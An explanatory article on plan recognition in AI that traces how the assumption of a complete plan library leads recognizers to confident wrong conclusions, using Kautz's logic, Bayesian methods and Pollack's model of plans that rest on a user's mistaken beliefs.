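# The complete plan library assumption, and recognizing novel, flawed and unknown plans

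## What plan recognition is and what a plan library contains

Plan recognition is the artificial intelligence task of inferring what someone is trying to do, and how they mean to do it, from the actions they take. It is the reverse of planning, in which a program starts with a goal and looks for actions that would reach it. Kautz (1991) points out in *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation* that a plan recognizer gets a sparse, fragmented account of what happened and has to return a full one, including steps that nobody saw and steps the person has yet to take.

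From the 1980s on, most plan recognizers compared a person's observed actions with a stored collection of plans, called a plan library. Their designers usually assumed that the library contained every plan the person might follow. This is called the completeness assumption, and it often fails because people routinely follow plans that aren't in the library.

Every plan recognition problem has an actor and an observer, the person or program that tries to infer the actor's plan. Pollack (1986), in *A Model of Plan Inference that Distinguishes Between the Beliefs of Actors and Observers*, used these terms because she needed to separate the actor's beliefs from the observer's. Much of the earlier work had treated them as one set.

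*Retroactive Recognition of Interleaved Plans for Natural Language Dialogue* (Blaylock, 2001) shows that the right answer to a question can depend on the asker's plan. A man asks a robot, "Do you have a watch?" If he has just glanced at his bare wrist, the robot should tell him the time. If he and a friend are arguing about what kind of watch robots wear, it should name the brand. If he is the television hero MacGyver, trapped with the robot in a burning room and holding duct tape and a pencil, it should simply say yes, because he wants the watch as a part for something he is about to build.

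### Goals, plans and actions

An action is a single thing the actor does. A goal is what the actor wants to achieve, and a plan is the set of actions, with the relations among them, by which the actor intends to achieve it. The same activity can be an action or a goal, depending on the level at which it is described. Van-Horenbeke and Peer (2021), in *Activity, Plan, and Goal Recognition*, give the example of going to the bakery, which is an action for someone who wants bread but also a goal with leaving the house as one of its steps. Getting bread, in turn, is a step towards having lunch.

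Researchers also distinguish goal recognition, which identifies only the goal, from plan recognition, which also identifies the plan for reaching it, though many blur the two in practice. In *What's the Context?*, a survey of the assumptions behind goal recognition, Masters and Vered (2021) found papers that use the terms interchangeably. They argue for keeping the terms separate because an observer who knows the plan knows the goal, but the reverse is not always true. The distinction matters when a library is incomplete, since a person can pursue a familiar goal using a plan that the library doesn't contain.

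### Whether the actor wants to be understood

In keyhole recognition the actor does nothing to help or hinder the observer, because he either does not know that anyone is watching or does not care. In intended recognition the actor wants the observer to understand and shapes his behavior accordingly. Kautz credits both terms to Philip Cohen, Raymond Perrault and James Allen, who worked on programs that answer questions. Cohen, Perrault and Allen (1982) observed in *Beyond question answering* that people expect such a program to respond to goals they have not stated. Allen had studied transcripts from an information booth at a Toronto train station, where a typical traveler asked only when the Montreal train left. The clerk worked out that the traveler meant to board, and gave the gate as well as the time.

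In adversarial plan recognition, the actor wants the observer to fail. Geib and Goldman (2001), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition for Hostile Agents*, give the example of a hacker who steals information in five steps: scan the system, break in, gain full privileges, export the data and clean up the traces. The hacker hides what she can, so the observer can't assume that it sees every action and has to infer the ones it missed. If the observer sees someone gain full privileges but saw no scan or break-in, both must have happened unseen, because they come earlier in the library's plan.

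That inference can be wrong if the library is missing a method. If a hacker logged in with a stolen password, she would not have needed to scan anything, but the observer would still infer a scan. An adversary, unlike a hiker, also has a motive to find a method that the defenders have not listed. In conversation, a puzzled observer can ask for clarification. In keyhole recognition, the person being observed has no such motive and the observer cannot ask. Masters and Vered found that keyhole recognition is the default when authors do not specify the type.

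### What recognizers were for

Much of the early work aimed to help people use computers. WIZARD, a help system for the VAX/VMS operating system, watched what users typed and suggested shorter ways to do the same thing. For example, if someone copied a file and then deleted the original, it suggested the rename command. The Unix Consultant took beginners' questions in English and tried to find the intention behind each one. Another system, by Karen Huff and Victor Lesser, followed programmers as they edited and compiled, and used the plan it inferred to correct mistyped commands. Blaylock's survey also covers story understanding, an advising system for college students, a translation system for people making business appointments, and military programs that inferred enemy plans from the movements of ships and aircraft.

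In tutoring, the student's plan is often wrong, and the tutor needs to know what that wrong plan is. Blaylock also reports the less enthusiastic view of a researcher named Johnson, who thought that plan recognition was useful for tutoring in some subjects but mattered less in tutoring than elsewhere, because a student working on a problem may have no plan at all.

In *A New Model of Plan Recognition*, Goldman, Geib and Miller (1999) wanted monitoring software to assist the operators of industrial plants during a crisis. These operators follow written procedures, so a plan library is much more natural here than for a household or a conversation.

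### Inside a plan library

Kautz's best-known illustration has four plans built from three steps.

| Plan | Steps |
|---|---|
| Go hiking | Go to the woods |
| Hunt | Get a gun; go to the woods |
| Rob a bank | Get a gun; go to a bank |
| Cash a check | Go to a bank |

Kautz calls the four plans in the left column End events, meaning activities a person does for their own sake and not as part of something larger. In his scheme, recognition means finding the End events that account for the observed steps. Every step in the table belongs to two plans, so a single observation can't identify which plan a person is following. For example, getting a gun fits both hunting and robbery, and going to a bank fits both robbery and cashing a check.

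Kautz writes each plan as a rule in logic. The rule for hunting is

Hunt(x) ⊃ GetGun(s1(x)) ∧ GoToWoods(s2(x)),

which reads: if x is a hunt, then x has one part, s1, that is getting a gun, and another part, s2, that is going to the woods. (The numbers only tell the parts apart and do not fix their order.) The rule runs from plan to steps. It licenses no conclusion in the other direction, from a gun to a hunt, and Kautz needed the completeness assumption to supply one.

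A stored plan is a template that leaves most details open. Kautz gives the example of a plan to get food by buying it at a supermarket. A person who walks to the A&P on Franklin Street is following that plan, even though it specifies neither the store nor how to get there. The library covers small variations like these.

Larger libraries have more structure. Goldman and his colleagues describe one for an imaginary space station, in which each goal branches into alternative methods and each method into steps. An astronaut who wants more electrical power can generate more or use less. Using less means opening an access panel and then shutting off two experiments in either order. Some steps belong to more than one method. Opening panel 1 and starting generator B, for example, is a way to get more power and also the beginning of a way to make more oxygen. The library also records circumstances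 that make a goal more likely, such as preparations for a spacewalk, which raise the odds that the astronaut wants power.

The same authors thought Kautz's End events too rigid. Plant operators with nothing else to do will glance at a temperature reading without any larger plan. An observer who assumes that checking the temperature must be a step towards raising it will infer a plan that doesn't exist. Kautz conceded that the idea of an End event might be problematic in general.

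A plan library typically doesn't explain why its steps work. The entry for hunting pairs a gun with the woods but doesn't explain what the gun is for. An action model would explain this by describing each action's preconditions (what has to be true before the action is possible) and effects (what the action changes). The early systems had this gap, and *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition*, a 2026 paper on recognizing goals with a planner, still lists it as a limitation of library methods, along with the need to enumerate the plans.

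### Four ways to fall outside the library

Kautz acknowledged that his theory covers only actors whose plans are correct and observers whose knowledge is complete. He recommended it for stereotyped behavior, where a designer can list in advance all the ways of reaching a goal. Real actors depart from these assumptions in at least four ways.

A man who hunts with a bow has a novel plan, meaning one that works but is missing from the library. The table contains his goal but not his method, so an observer who sees him drive to the woods without a gun will conclude that he is going hiking. MacGyver's escape using duct tape, a pencil and a watch is another example. To recognize either plan, the observer has to construct new plans, which it can do only if it knows what actions accomplish and can therefore infer that a bow will work in place of a gun.

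In Pollack's example of a flawed plan, she wants to know how her friend Kathy is feeling, believes that Kathy is in the hospital, and plans to call the hospital and ask for her room. Kathy has already gone home. The plan cannot work, but Pollack still has it, which is why she treats a plan as what the actor believes and intends. Adding more correct plans to the library would not help an observer recognize this one, because no correct plan reaches Kathy through the hospital switchboard. Adding the flawed plan as if it were correct would be worse, because the observer would then put the call through without mentioning that Kathy had left. The observer has to represent a belief it knows is false and attribute it to the caller. Most of the systems in Blaylock's survey could not do this, because they were built on the assumption that the user and the system knew exactly the same things about plans.

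Suppose a woman goes to the bank to put her grandmother's ring in a safe-deposit box. The table offers two explanations for a trip to the bank, cashing a check and robbery, and both are wrong because her goal is unlisted. Knowing more about how to cash checks or rob banks would not help the observer, and even a perfect action model would not be enough, because the observer needs to consider goals beyond those listed. Current work often excludes this case by definition. For example, *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation*, a 2026 paper, defines the recognition task with a given set of possible goals and assumes that the correct one is among them. Five years earlier, Masters and Vered had named goals from outside the known set as a subject for future research.

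Finally, suppose someone gets her gun, sets off for the woods to hunt, sees rain coming and goes home. The library contains hunting and the method she used, and she was not mistaken about how to hunt. The observer lacks a model of how people carry out plans that allows for dropping them, and so will go on expecting her in the woods. Goldman and his colleagues had already moved in this direction by considering which actions the actor could take next at each moment, so that the continued absence of an expected step counts as evidence against a plan. But in their model the actor chose her plans at the start of the episode, and in *Recognizing Plan/Goal Abandonment*, Geib and Goldman (2003) still called dropped plans an open problem, and a significant one for real systems.

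These cases can be hard for an observer to tell apart. Suppose a man takes a gun out of the cabinet, drives into town and walks into a bank. He may be on his way to hunt on private land and need cash for the owner's fee, which would be a novel plan. He may wrongly think that the bank sells hunting permits. The gun may be an heirloom that he wants to lock in a vault, or he may have given up on hunting for the day and be running errands. Robbery is the only plan in the table that includes both getting a gun and going to a bank, so the observer may not notice that the table is missing anything.

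People seem to handle such situations differently from most programs. In experiments from the 1970s that Blaylock recounts, subjects followed a sequence of actions and periodically summarized what the actor was trying to do. They tended to commit to a single, sketchy guess ("John is getting something to eat") and replace it when later actions ruled it out. Most recognizers since then have instead started with many candidates and eliminated them one by one, so they can only end with one of the original candidates or with none. When none is left, the observer still has to decide whose knowledge is wrong. Blaylock wrote in 2001 that nobody had yet worked out how a system in ordinary dialogue could tell that it, rather than the human, was in error.

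## How assuming a complete library turns observation into deduction

Suppose an observer who knows Kautz's four plans sees a woman get a gun. The observer can't deduce from the library's rules that she is going to hunt or rob a bank, though it seems obvious. The rules only let the observer infer steps from plans, so they would all remain true if she got the gun for some other reason, or for none. *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition*, Kautz's doctoral thesis (1987), describes two situations that satisfy every rule and include getting a gun, but in which nobody hunts or robs a bank. In one, getting the gun is the only thing that happens. In the other, someone also goes to a bank and cashes a check, and the gun has nothing to do with it.

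Kautz rejected the idea of repairing this by making the rules run both ways, so that having a gun and going to a bank would together imply a robbery. Under such rules, the observer would have to see every step before drawing any conclusion, but one of the main reasons for recognizing a plan is to predict the steps still to come. The observer would also wrongly infer a robbery when a man cashes a check on his way to a hunting trip.

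### The closure axiom

Kautz instead added an assumption about the library itself: every step is part of some plan, and the library lists every plan it could be part of. For guns, the assumption is

GetGun(x) ⊃ [∃y . Hunt(y) ∧ x = s1(y)] ∨ [∃y . RobBank(y) ∧ x = s1(y)],

which reads: if x is an act of getting a gun, then there is either a hunt or a bank robbery that has x as its first part. (The symbol ∃ means "there is", and ∨ means "or".) With this axiom in place, "she is hunting or robbing a bank" follows from the gun by ordinary deduction.

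A program can generate these axioms from any library. For each step, it collects all the plans that contain the step and joins them with "or". Kautz proved that the result is equivalent to a form of circumscription, a method that John McCarthy had devised for drawing conclusions from the absence of information. For example, before a planner can pick up a block, it must establish that nothing is on top of it. If the planner can't prove that something is there, circumscription lets it conclude that the block is clear.

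Kautz needed two further assumptions of the same kind. The first is that the listed varieties of a plan are the only ones. In his example, someone whose cookbook contains marinara, Alfredo and pesto watches a cook make a sauce. If the observer can rule out Alfredo and pesto, the sauce must be marinara. Kautz compares this to Sherlock Holmes's method of eliminating the impossible. But if the cook is making a mushroom sauce, which is not in the cookbook, the observer who rules out Alfredo and pesto will still conclude that it is marinara. The second assumption is that two kinds of plan exclude each other unless the library lists something that is both. For example, the observer assumes that no pasta dish is also a meat dish unless the library includes one, such as meat ravioli. Kautz was clear that anyone who enlarges the library has to revise the assumptions too.

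### From a gun and a bank to a robbery

Suppose the woman with the gun now goes to a bank. The closure axioms don't yet show that she is robbing it, because she could be hunting and cashing a check, one step belonging to each plan. Kautz therefore assumed that people pursue as few top-level plans (his End events) as the observations allow, and appealed to Occam's razor in support. Here the assumption is that there is only one:

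End(x) ∧ End(y) ⊃ x = y.

The argument then goes through in five steps.

1. Getting the gun is part of a hunt or a robbery, by the closure axiom for guns.
2. Going to the bank is part of cashing a check or a robbery, by the closure axiom for banks.
3. There is only one top-level plan, so both actions belong to it.
4. A hunt is neither a robbery nor an act of cashing a check, so the plan is not a hunt.
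5. The plan is a robbery.

If the observer already knows that she is not robbing the bank, assuming a single plan leads to a contradiction. The observer then allows two plans and concludes that she is hunting and cashing a check. In general, Kautz's observer uses the smallest number of plans consistent with everything known. The theory handles interleaved plans in the same way.

### The bank guard

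Suppose the actor is instead a bank guard, who gets his gun, goes to the bank and stands by the door until closing time. Because the library has no entry for guarding a bank, the same five steps that applied to the woman lead the observer to conclude that he is robbing the bank.

The observer's logic is valid, but the closure axioms in steps 1 and 2 are false, because the guard got his gun neither to hunt nor to rob, and he didn't go to the bank to rob it or to cash a check. The assumption that he has only one plan is true, but it turns two false either-or claims into the specific conclusion that he is robbing the bank. Because that conclusion is deduced, it comes with no estimate of doubt that might prompt someone to check it.

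Further information doesn't necessarily help. If the bank's manager vouches that the man is not a robber, the observer uses two plans to explain his actions and concludes that he is a hunter who has stopped to cash a check. The premises contradict each other only if someone adds that he isn't hunting either, because then no listed plan accounts for the gun. Kautz suggested that when recognition fails, it might be time to use a separate learning component.

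The 1990 thesis *Assimilation in Plan Recognition via Truth Maintenance with Reduced Redundancy* says that systems with complete libraries simply fail when they meet a novel plan. Failure would be an improvement in the guard's case, but it wouldn't occur there. A recognizer fails visibly only when the stored plans can't account for what it observes, and each of the guard's steps fits a stored plan.

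Adding guard duty to the library removes the error but leaves the observer with "robbing or guarding", since either one explains both steps with a single plan. The logic can't use the fact that guards come to work every day and robbers rarely do. Kautz acknowledged that his theory was too weak when the observer needs the most likely plan, and thought it could be extended with probabilities.

### Why Kautz made the assumption anyway

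Kautz was reacting to earlier methods that produced too many explanations and gave no principled way to choose among them. James Allen had used rules under which an action "may" imply any plan that contains it. Kautz objected that such rules generate staggering numbers of possible plans, and that the theory did not determine which rules to apply or when to stop. He wanted every conclusion to follow from explicitly stated assumptions.

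Stating the assumption was an advance, because others were making it without saying so. Van Beek writes in *An Investigation of Probabilistic Interpretations of Heuristics in Plan Recognition* that Pollack was the first to notice this, though she also made the assumption in her own work.

Kautz also had practical reasons for assuming a complete library. The assumption is plausible for the stereotyped behavior he had in mind. In his main example, the cook and the observer know exactly the same recipes. He also worried about the size of the search, because a recognizer that can build new plans by chaining actions together can build infinitely many. He therefore kept to stored plans until someone found a way to control the search. Even with a fixed library, Kautz calculated that there could be on the order of 2ⁿ ways to group n observations into plans, or about a million for twenty observations.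 In *Assessing the Complexity of Plan Recognition*, Geib later worked out which properties of a library increase the number of explanations a recognizer has to consider.

The computation that search requires is a good reason to leave plans out of the library, but it isn't evidence that people don't follow them. Kautz defended the assumptions more directly by arguing that they are reasonable because the library encodes everything the observer knows about events. That justifies an observer in having no other plan to propose, but it is a much weaker reason to adopt the closure axiom, under which no other plan exists. The difference hardly matters in a kitchen with a shared cookbook, but it matters a great deal if a man is standing in a bank with a gun for a reason the library doesn't include.

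### Kautz's caveats and the Error event

Kautz acknowledged several of these limits. His theory assumes that every act is purposeful, whereas real people make planning errors and change their minds. He called the inability to recognize new plans another serious limitation, but added that understanding a new plan might be considered an advanced kind of learning rather than recognition. In his thesis, he described a possible partial answer, in which an observer who has ruled out every pasta dish in the library might still conclude that the cook is making some kind of pasta. To allow this, he would have had to weaken the assumption that the library lists every kind of pasta dish.

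To handle simple errors, he proposed that the designer add an End event called Error, with one variety for each observable action. Any action can then be either a step in a real plan or an error on its own. Because the observer prefers explanations with fewer End events, it infers errors mainly when real plans can't explain the observations with as few.

Even with the catch-all, the observer still concludes that the guard is robbing the bank, because treating both of his actions as errors takes two End events and robbery takes only one. If the manager then rules out robbery, the remaining explanations all take two End events: two errors, hunting plus cashing a check, or one error plus one real plan. The observer can no longer draw any definite conclusion. Even if the observer had settled on two errors, that would have misdescribed a man who did nothing wrong and given no idea of what he would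 do next. Error works best for stray actions, such as a mistyped command in an otherwise familiar task. The actions in a novel plan belong together, but Error treats them as unrelated.

### The same assumption in grammars

Other researchers, including Candace Sidner, treated plan recognition as parsing, the process of working out a sentence's structure from the rules of a grammar. Marc Vilain also took this approach in *Getting Serious about Parsing Plans* (1990). In a grammar of plans, actions correspond to words, and each plan is a rule for combining them. A hunt consists of getting a gun and then going to the woods, much as a simple sentence consists of a subject followed by a verb.

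A grammar also defines which sequences are possible. If the only rule that combines a gun with a bank is the one for robbery, a parser looking for a single plan will find robbery, just as Kautz's observer did. Huff and Lesser's system for following programmers' work used such a grammar, with extra operators for mixing several tasks. Kautz reports that it preferred to attach a new action to a task already under way rather than start another, and that its rule for programming work had three alternatives: programming, documentation and making errors. The third is a catch-all much like his own Error event.

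A grammar with probabilities still assumes a complete library. *Probabilistic State-Dependent Grammars for Plan Recognition* (Pynadath, 2013) describes grammars in which the probability of each rule depends on the state of the actor and the surroundings, with applications to traffic monitoring and air combat. In such a grammar, if the actor is wearing a uniform, robbery could become less likely and cashing a check more likely. But the probabilities of the alternatives at each choice add up to one, so any rule missing from the grammar has a probability of zero in every state.

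### The same assumption in probabilities

A Bayesian recognizer gives each plan a prior probability, which is how likely the plan is before the observer sees anything, and a likelihood, which is how probable the observed actions are if the actor is following that plan. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and divides by the total for all the plans:

P(plan | actions) = P(actions | plan) × P(plan) ÷ Σ P(actions | other) × P(other),

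where the sum on the right runs over every plan in the set, including the one in question. Charniak and Goldman (1991), in *A Probabilistic Model of Plan Recognition*, used rules and a knowledge base to build a network of possible explanations, and then picked out the plans with the highest probability. This solves the problem of guards and robbers once both are in the knowledge base. But Kautz noted that Bayesian analysis makes the equivalent of his own closure assumption, because it takes the hypotheses to be exhaustive. Dividing by the total forces the listed plans to share all of the probability, however badly they fit. In his thesis he made the related point that probability theory can compare hypotheses but doesn't generate them.

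Van Beek examined how the two approaches are related. He asked when four published rules of thumb for choosing between explanations, including Kautz's preference for the fewest plans, pick the most probable explanation. His test library had three plans (hunting, robbing a bank and cashing a check) and two actions (getting a gun and going to a bank). Each plan and each action either occurs or doesn't, which gives 32 combinations. Assuming that the library is complete gives 24 of them probability zero and leaves eight.

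Van Beek found that, given a complete library, the rules of thumb have a probabilistic justification if and only if any two basic plans that share a step are equally likely. Robbery shares the gun with hunting and the bank with cashing a check, so all three would have to be equally common, but they aren't. He also showed that small differences in probability can change which explanation is preferred. If the three plans are independent and each has a probability of one half, robbery alone is exactly as probable as hunting and cashing a check without robbery. Raising the probabilities of hunting and cashing a check to 0.51 makes robbery alone the less probable explanation.

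His result does not carry over to an incomplete library, even if all the listed plans are equally likely. The 24 combinations with probability zero include the one in which a man gets a gun and goes to a bank while following none of the three plans, as the guard does. Van Beek came close to this case when he supposed that the observer learns the actor is a law enforcement officer. He suggested that hunting and cashing a check might then be a better explanation than robbery. That explanation may fit an officer on his day off, but the library has no plan for one on duty at the bank.

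### What one missing plan does to the numbers

Suppose a man collects a gun, puts on a uniform and enters a bank by the staff door. The observer considers two plans, robbery and cashing a check, and gives them equal priors. Equal priors are artificial here, but van Beek's result requires them. A robber would behave this way with probability 0.002, and someone cashing a check with probability 0.0001. Robbery is therefore twenty times as likely as cashing a check and has a probability of 0.002 ÷ 0.0021, or about 95%.

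Suppose we add guard duty with a prior of only 0.05 and split the remaining 0.95 equally between the other two plans. Half of all guards would do exactly what the man did.

| Plan | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rob the bank | 0.475 | 0.002 | 0.00095 | about 4% |
| Cash a check | 0.475 | 0.0001 | 0.0000475 | under 1% |
| Guard the bank | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.025 | about 96% |

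Robbery is still twenty times as likely as cashing a check. The observer compared the two listed plans correctly, but the 95% meant only that robbery was the better of two very poor explanations. Watching for longer would make matters worse. If the man does the same thing the next morning, and the observer treats the two mornings as independent evidence, the ratio becomes 400 to 1. With no guard plan in the library, the observer is then more than 99.7% sure of robbery.

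Recent recognizers still choose from closed sets of goals, including those in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) and *GRAIL* (2026), which recognizes goals by imitation learning. *WoRD* (2026) infers which of a fixed set of destinations a moving agent is heading for. When the true destination is missing from the set, WoRD becomes less certain, while a competing method, OWR, assigns high confidence to a wrong destination. Uncertainty is safer, but probability spread across several wrong destinations looks the same as real ambiguity between them, so a system that waits for more evidence could wait indefinitely.

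### Why "none of the above" is hard to use

An observer could add a "none of the above" hypothesis and give it a prior of 0.05. That number is a guess, but a designer could estimate the prior by counting how often past actors did something that wasn't in the library. The likelihood is harder to estimate, because someone has to say how probable it is that a man would collect a gun, put on a uniform and use the staff door if he were following a plan nobody has described.

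The likelihood of 0.5 applies only to guards, but the catch-all "none of the above" also covers film crews, locksmiths and people depositing jewelry. Its likelihood is an average over these plans, weighted by how common each one is. If a tenth of the people with unlisted plans are guards, and hardly any of the others would act this way, the likelihood is about 0.05 and the catch-all gets about 71% of the probability. If only one in a thousand is a guard, the likelihood is 0.0005 and the catch-all gets about 2%. To choose between these figures, the designer would need to know which plans are missing and how common they are, and a designer who knew that could add them to the library.

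Even ordinary likelihoods can be hard to set. Van Beek criticized Charniak and Goldman for setting one probability at 1 divided by the number of liquor stores, and asked which liquor stores one was supposed to count. A likelihood under "none of the above" is harder to set, because that hypothesis doesn't even specify a definite kind of thing to count. A designer could treat every sequence of actions as equally probable under it, but with 10,000 possible sequences, each would have a likelihood of 0.0001, and the catch-all would end up with a probability of about half a percent. Robbery would again be the most probable explanation, because the catch-all's probability is spread over every possible sequence, leaving very little for any particular one.

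Even when an observer chooses the catch-all, it is less useful than a plan. An observer who recognizes that a man is a guard can predict that he will stay by the door until closing time, but one who settles on "none of the above" can't predict what the man will do next and still has to decide whether to call the police.

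## Inferring plans that rest on a user's mistaken beliefs

The bank guard's plan worked, so a designer who thought of it could have added it to the library. Plans that rest on a mistake are harder to include, and people who need help make a lot of mistakes. *Information sought and information provided* (Pollack, 1985) uses transcripts of computer-mail users asking an expert for advice to investigate the claim that people often don't know what they need to find out. If the claim is true, the expert has to notice when someone is asking the wrong question and address the goal behind it. In the transcripts, the expert sometimes explained how to do something other than what the user had asked about.

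### One set of rules for two people

James Allen's program for answering travelers' questions used rules like this one: if the system believes that someone wants P to be true, and P is a precondition of some action, the system may infer that he wants to perform the action. Pollack asked who is supposed to believe that P is a precondition. If only the observer believes it, the observer may infer a plan the actor doesn't have. If the actor believes it, the observer needs a way to find that out. Allen's system had a single set of rules linking preconditions to actions, and in practice it treated them as beliefs of both the observer and the actor.

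*Plan Recognition For Intelligent Interfaces* (1988) reports that researchers typically took this shortcut, which let one library serve all the agents. Pollack argued that it could cause the observer to miss a mistaken plan and that the observer would then also fail to give a useful answer, which was the reason for inferring the plan.

### Having a plan that cannot work

Pollack followed the philosopher Michael Bratman in distinguishing two meanings of the word "plan". It can mean an abstract structure, such as a set of steps that leads to a result, or a state of mind. Programs that make plans use the first meaning, because the steps they produce have to work. Pollack thought that an observer needs the second, because the observer is trying to find out what someone has in mind.

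By her definition, a person has a plan to do something, consisting of a set of acts, if he meets six conditions:

1. He believes that he can carry out each act.
2. He believes that carrying out the acts will mean doing the thing he wants to do.
3. He believes that each act plays a role in the plan.
4. He intends to carry out each act.
5. He intends to carry out the acts as a way of doing the thing he wants to do.
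6. He intends each act to play a role in the plan.

None of these requires his beliefs to be true, so Pollack's plan to phone the hospital that Kathy has left meets all six. A plan is invalid when at least one of the beliefs in it is false and, as a result, the person can't do something he intends. (Researchers who infer people's rewards from their behavior later ran into a similar problem, because someone acting on a false belief can look as though he wanted the result he got.)

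An act can play a role in a plan by generating another act or by enabling one. One act generates another if doing the first is all it takes to do the second. For example, typing "DEL ." at the prompt of a mail program generates deleting the current message. One act enables another if it sets up the circumstances the other needs. Typing "HEADER 15" makes message 15 the current one, so that "DEL ." will delete it, but the user still has to type "DEL .". Generation holds between particular acts, not between kinds of act. Pollack notes that she typed "DEL ." while writing her paper and deleted nothing, because she wasn't typing it to a mail program.

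She limited her formal model to what she called simple plans, in which every act generates the next. For an actor G who at time t₁ plans to do αₙ at time t₂ by doing α₁ to αₙ₋₁, the six conditions become four:

- BEL(G, EXEC(αᵢ, G, t₂), t₁), for every act: G believes he can do it.
- BEL(G, GEN(αᵢ, αᵢ₊₁, G, t₂), t₁), for every act but the last: G believes it will generate the next.
- INT(G, αᵢ, t₂, t₁), for every act: G intends to do it.
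- INT(G, by(αᵢ, αᵢ₊₁), t₂, t₁), for every act but the last: G intends to do the next act by doing this one.

### Keeping Tom out of the mail file

In Pollack's main example, a user asks an expert how to set the permissions on his mail file to "faculty-read only", because he wants to stop Tom from reading it. The user is the actor and the expert is the observer. The expert infers a plan with two acts, in which the user sets the permissions and thereby keeps Tom out.

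Under the definition, this means she thinks he believes that he can set the permissions, that he can keep Tom out, and that setting the permissions will keep Tom out. She can compare each of these beliefs with her own. If she thinks he can't do one of the acts, that act is unexecutable. She might tell him that there is no such setting, but that he could protect the file by moving it to a password-protected subdirectory. If she thinks setting the permissions won't keep Tom out, the plan is ill-formed. She might then give him the command but warn him that it won't stop Tom, because Tom is the system manager and file permissions don't apply to system managers. If she agrees with all three beliefs, she considers the plan valid and just gives him the command.

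The three points can combine in eight ways.

| Can he set the permissions? | Would that keep Tom out? | Can he keep Tom out at all? | What the expert can tell him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The command |
| Yes | Yes | No | Impossible combination |
| No | Yes | Yes | He can't set them, but another method will work |
| No | Yes | No | He can't set them, and he can't keep Tom out |
| Yes | No | Yes | The command won't stop Tom, but another method will |
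| Yes | No | No | The command won't stop Tom, and neither will anything else |
| No | No | Yes | He can't set them, and it wouldn't help, but another method will |
| No | No | No | He can't set them, it wouldn't help, and neither will anything else |

The second row contradicts itself. If he can set the permissions, and setting them would keep Tom out, then he can keep Tom out. Pollack states the general rule as

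EXEC(α, G, t) ∧ GEN(α, β, G, t) ⊃ EXEC(β, G, t),

which reads: if G can do α, and doing α would generate β, then G can do β. Nothing rules out the other seven. A step that the user can't take might still have worked if he could have taken it, and a goal may be within reach even though his own method fails.

Pollack thought that what an expert should include in a reply depends on the row, as well as on what is relevant and what is salient in the conversation.

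### Questions that make no sense

Suppose the user says that he wants to talk to Kathy, so he needs to find out how to stand on his head. Pollack thought that "Huh?" would be a perfectly reasonable response. The user still has a plan by the six conditions, since he evidently intends to stand on his head and believes that this will help him talk to Kathy. The expert believes it won't, so the model would classify his plan as ill-formed, like the plan to phone the hospital. Unlike with the hospital plan, though, she can't tell him what is wrong with it, because she has no idea why he thinks it would work. Pollack calls such a query incoherent.

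The question about the mail file can also become incoherent. If the expert thinks that she and the user both know Tom is a member of the faculty, she will be baffled when the user asks to keep him out by restricting the file to faculty. The user's goal and the command he asks about are the same as before, and only the expert's view of what he knows has changed.

Pollack therefore required the expert to find an explanatory plan, or eplan. This is a plan in which, for each belief that one act will generate another, the expert also attributes to the user a belief that explains it. The explanation consists of a general rule and the belief that its condition holds. For the hospital call, the rule is

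CGEN(call(X), establish-channel(Y), at(X, Y)),

which reads: calling place X puts the caller in touch with person Y, provided that Y is at X. (CGEN stands for "conditionally generates".) Someone who believes this, and believes that Kathy is in the hospital, has a reason to phone the hospital. The expert can see the reason and also see that it is out of date.

She knows of no rule that connects standing on one's head with talking to Kathy. Pollack conceded that the question would make sense in invented circumstances, such as Kathy hanging upside down in gravity boots. So whether a query is incoherent depends on what the observer knows, and an expert who has just seen Kathy may understand a question that baffles other experts.

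### Two rules and two corrections about Tom

To find explanatory beliefs, the expert starts from her own. She believes

CGEN(set-permissions(X, P, Y), prevent(X, P, Z), ¬member(Z, Y) ∧ ¬system-mgr(Z)),

which reads: setting permission P on file X to group Y keeps out person Z, provided that Z is neither a member of the group nor the system manager.

Pollack's first inference rule lets the person answering assume that the user shares her belief that permissions keep out anyone except the system manager, and that he thinks this condition is met. On this reading, the user understands permissions correctly but wrongly thinks that Tom isn't the system manager. To correct him, she says that the command won't keep Tom out because "he's the system manager."

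The second rule lets her attribute to the user a version of her own belief with one condition missing. If she leaves out the exception for the system manager, the belief she attributes to him is that the setting keeps out everyone who isn't in the group. He may already know what Tom's job is, in which case the first correction would tell him nothing new. He needs to hear that file permissions don't apply to the system manager. If he is wrong about both Tom's job and the permissions, she has to correct both mistakes.

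The expert's choice of rule depends on what she already thinks the user knows. She may attribute a belief to him only if she has no reason to think he believes the opposite. If she thinks they both know Tom is the system manager, she therefore cannot use the first rule, and the second supplies the explanation. If she knows nothing either way, both explanations are possible, and Pollack's paper leaves aside how she should choose between them. *Ascribing Plans to Agents* (Konolige and Pollack, 1989) later treated attributing beliefs and intentions as a matter of competing arguments, so that an observer could state why she preferred one candidate to another.

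The second correction is the main advance. Although no existing system had produced the first, Pollack acknowledged that one could have in principle, because the expert and the user agree about how permissions work and disagree only about Tom. The hospital call is a similar case, since both sides agree about how telephones work. To produce the second correction, the observer has to attribute to someone else a belief about actions that the observer rejects, and a system with one shared set of rules can't do that.

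As Pollack wrote it, however, the second rule is too permissive, because it lets the expert drop any condition. In the case where Tom is on the faculty and everyone knows it, the expert could drop the condition about group membership and conclude that the user thinks a restricted file keeps out everyone except the system manager, even members of the group. That would explain the user's question, so the question would count as ill-formed, whereas Pollack wanted it to count as incoherent. To avoid this, the expert needs a separate reason to think the user knows that group members can read the file. She may well have one, since someone who asks for "faculty-read" presumably expects the faculty to be able to read the file, but it doesn't come from the rule.

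Users can also make mistakes that don't involve a missing condition. Pollack allowed for further rules to cover other variations and typical misconceptions, and Calistri (1990) later counted sixteen ways a user can construct a plan improperly.

### What SPIRIT could and could not do

Pollack built the model into SPIRIT ("System for Plan Inference that Reasons about Invalidities Too"), a program that answered questions about computer mail. She described it as a demonstration system and programmed only a few key examples, though she expected that adding to its knowledge would be straightforward. SPIRIT shows that her definitions are precise enough for a computer to use, but it gives little evidence of how many of the mistakes in real transcripts her rules would explain. It also couldn't judge what was relevant, so it always gave the most complete answer it could.

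The restriction to simple plans rules out many plans. It excludes even typing "HEADER 15" and then "DEL ." to delete a message, because the first command only prepares for the second. It also excludes Kautz's hunting plan, because getting a gun makes hunting possible but doesn't amount to hunting.

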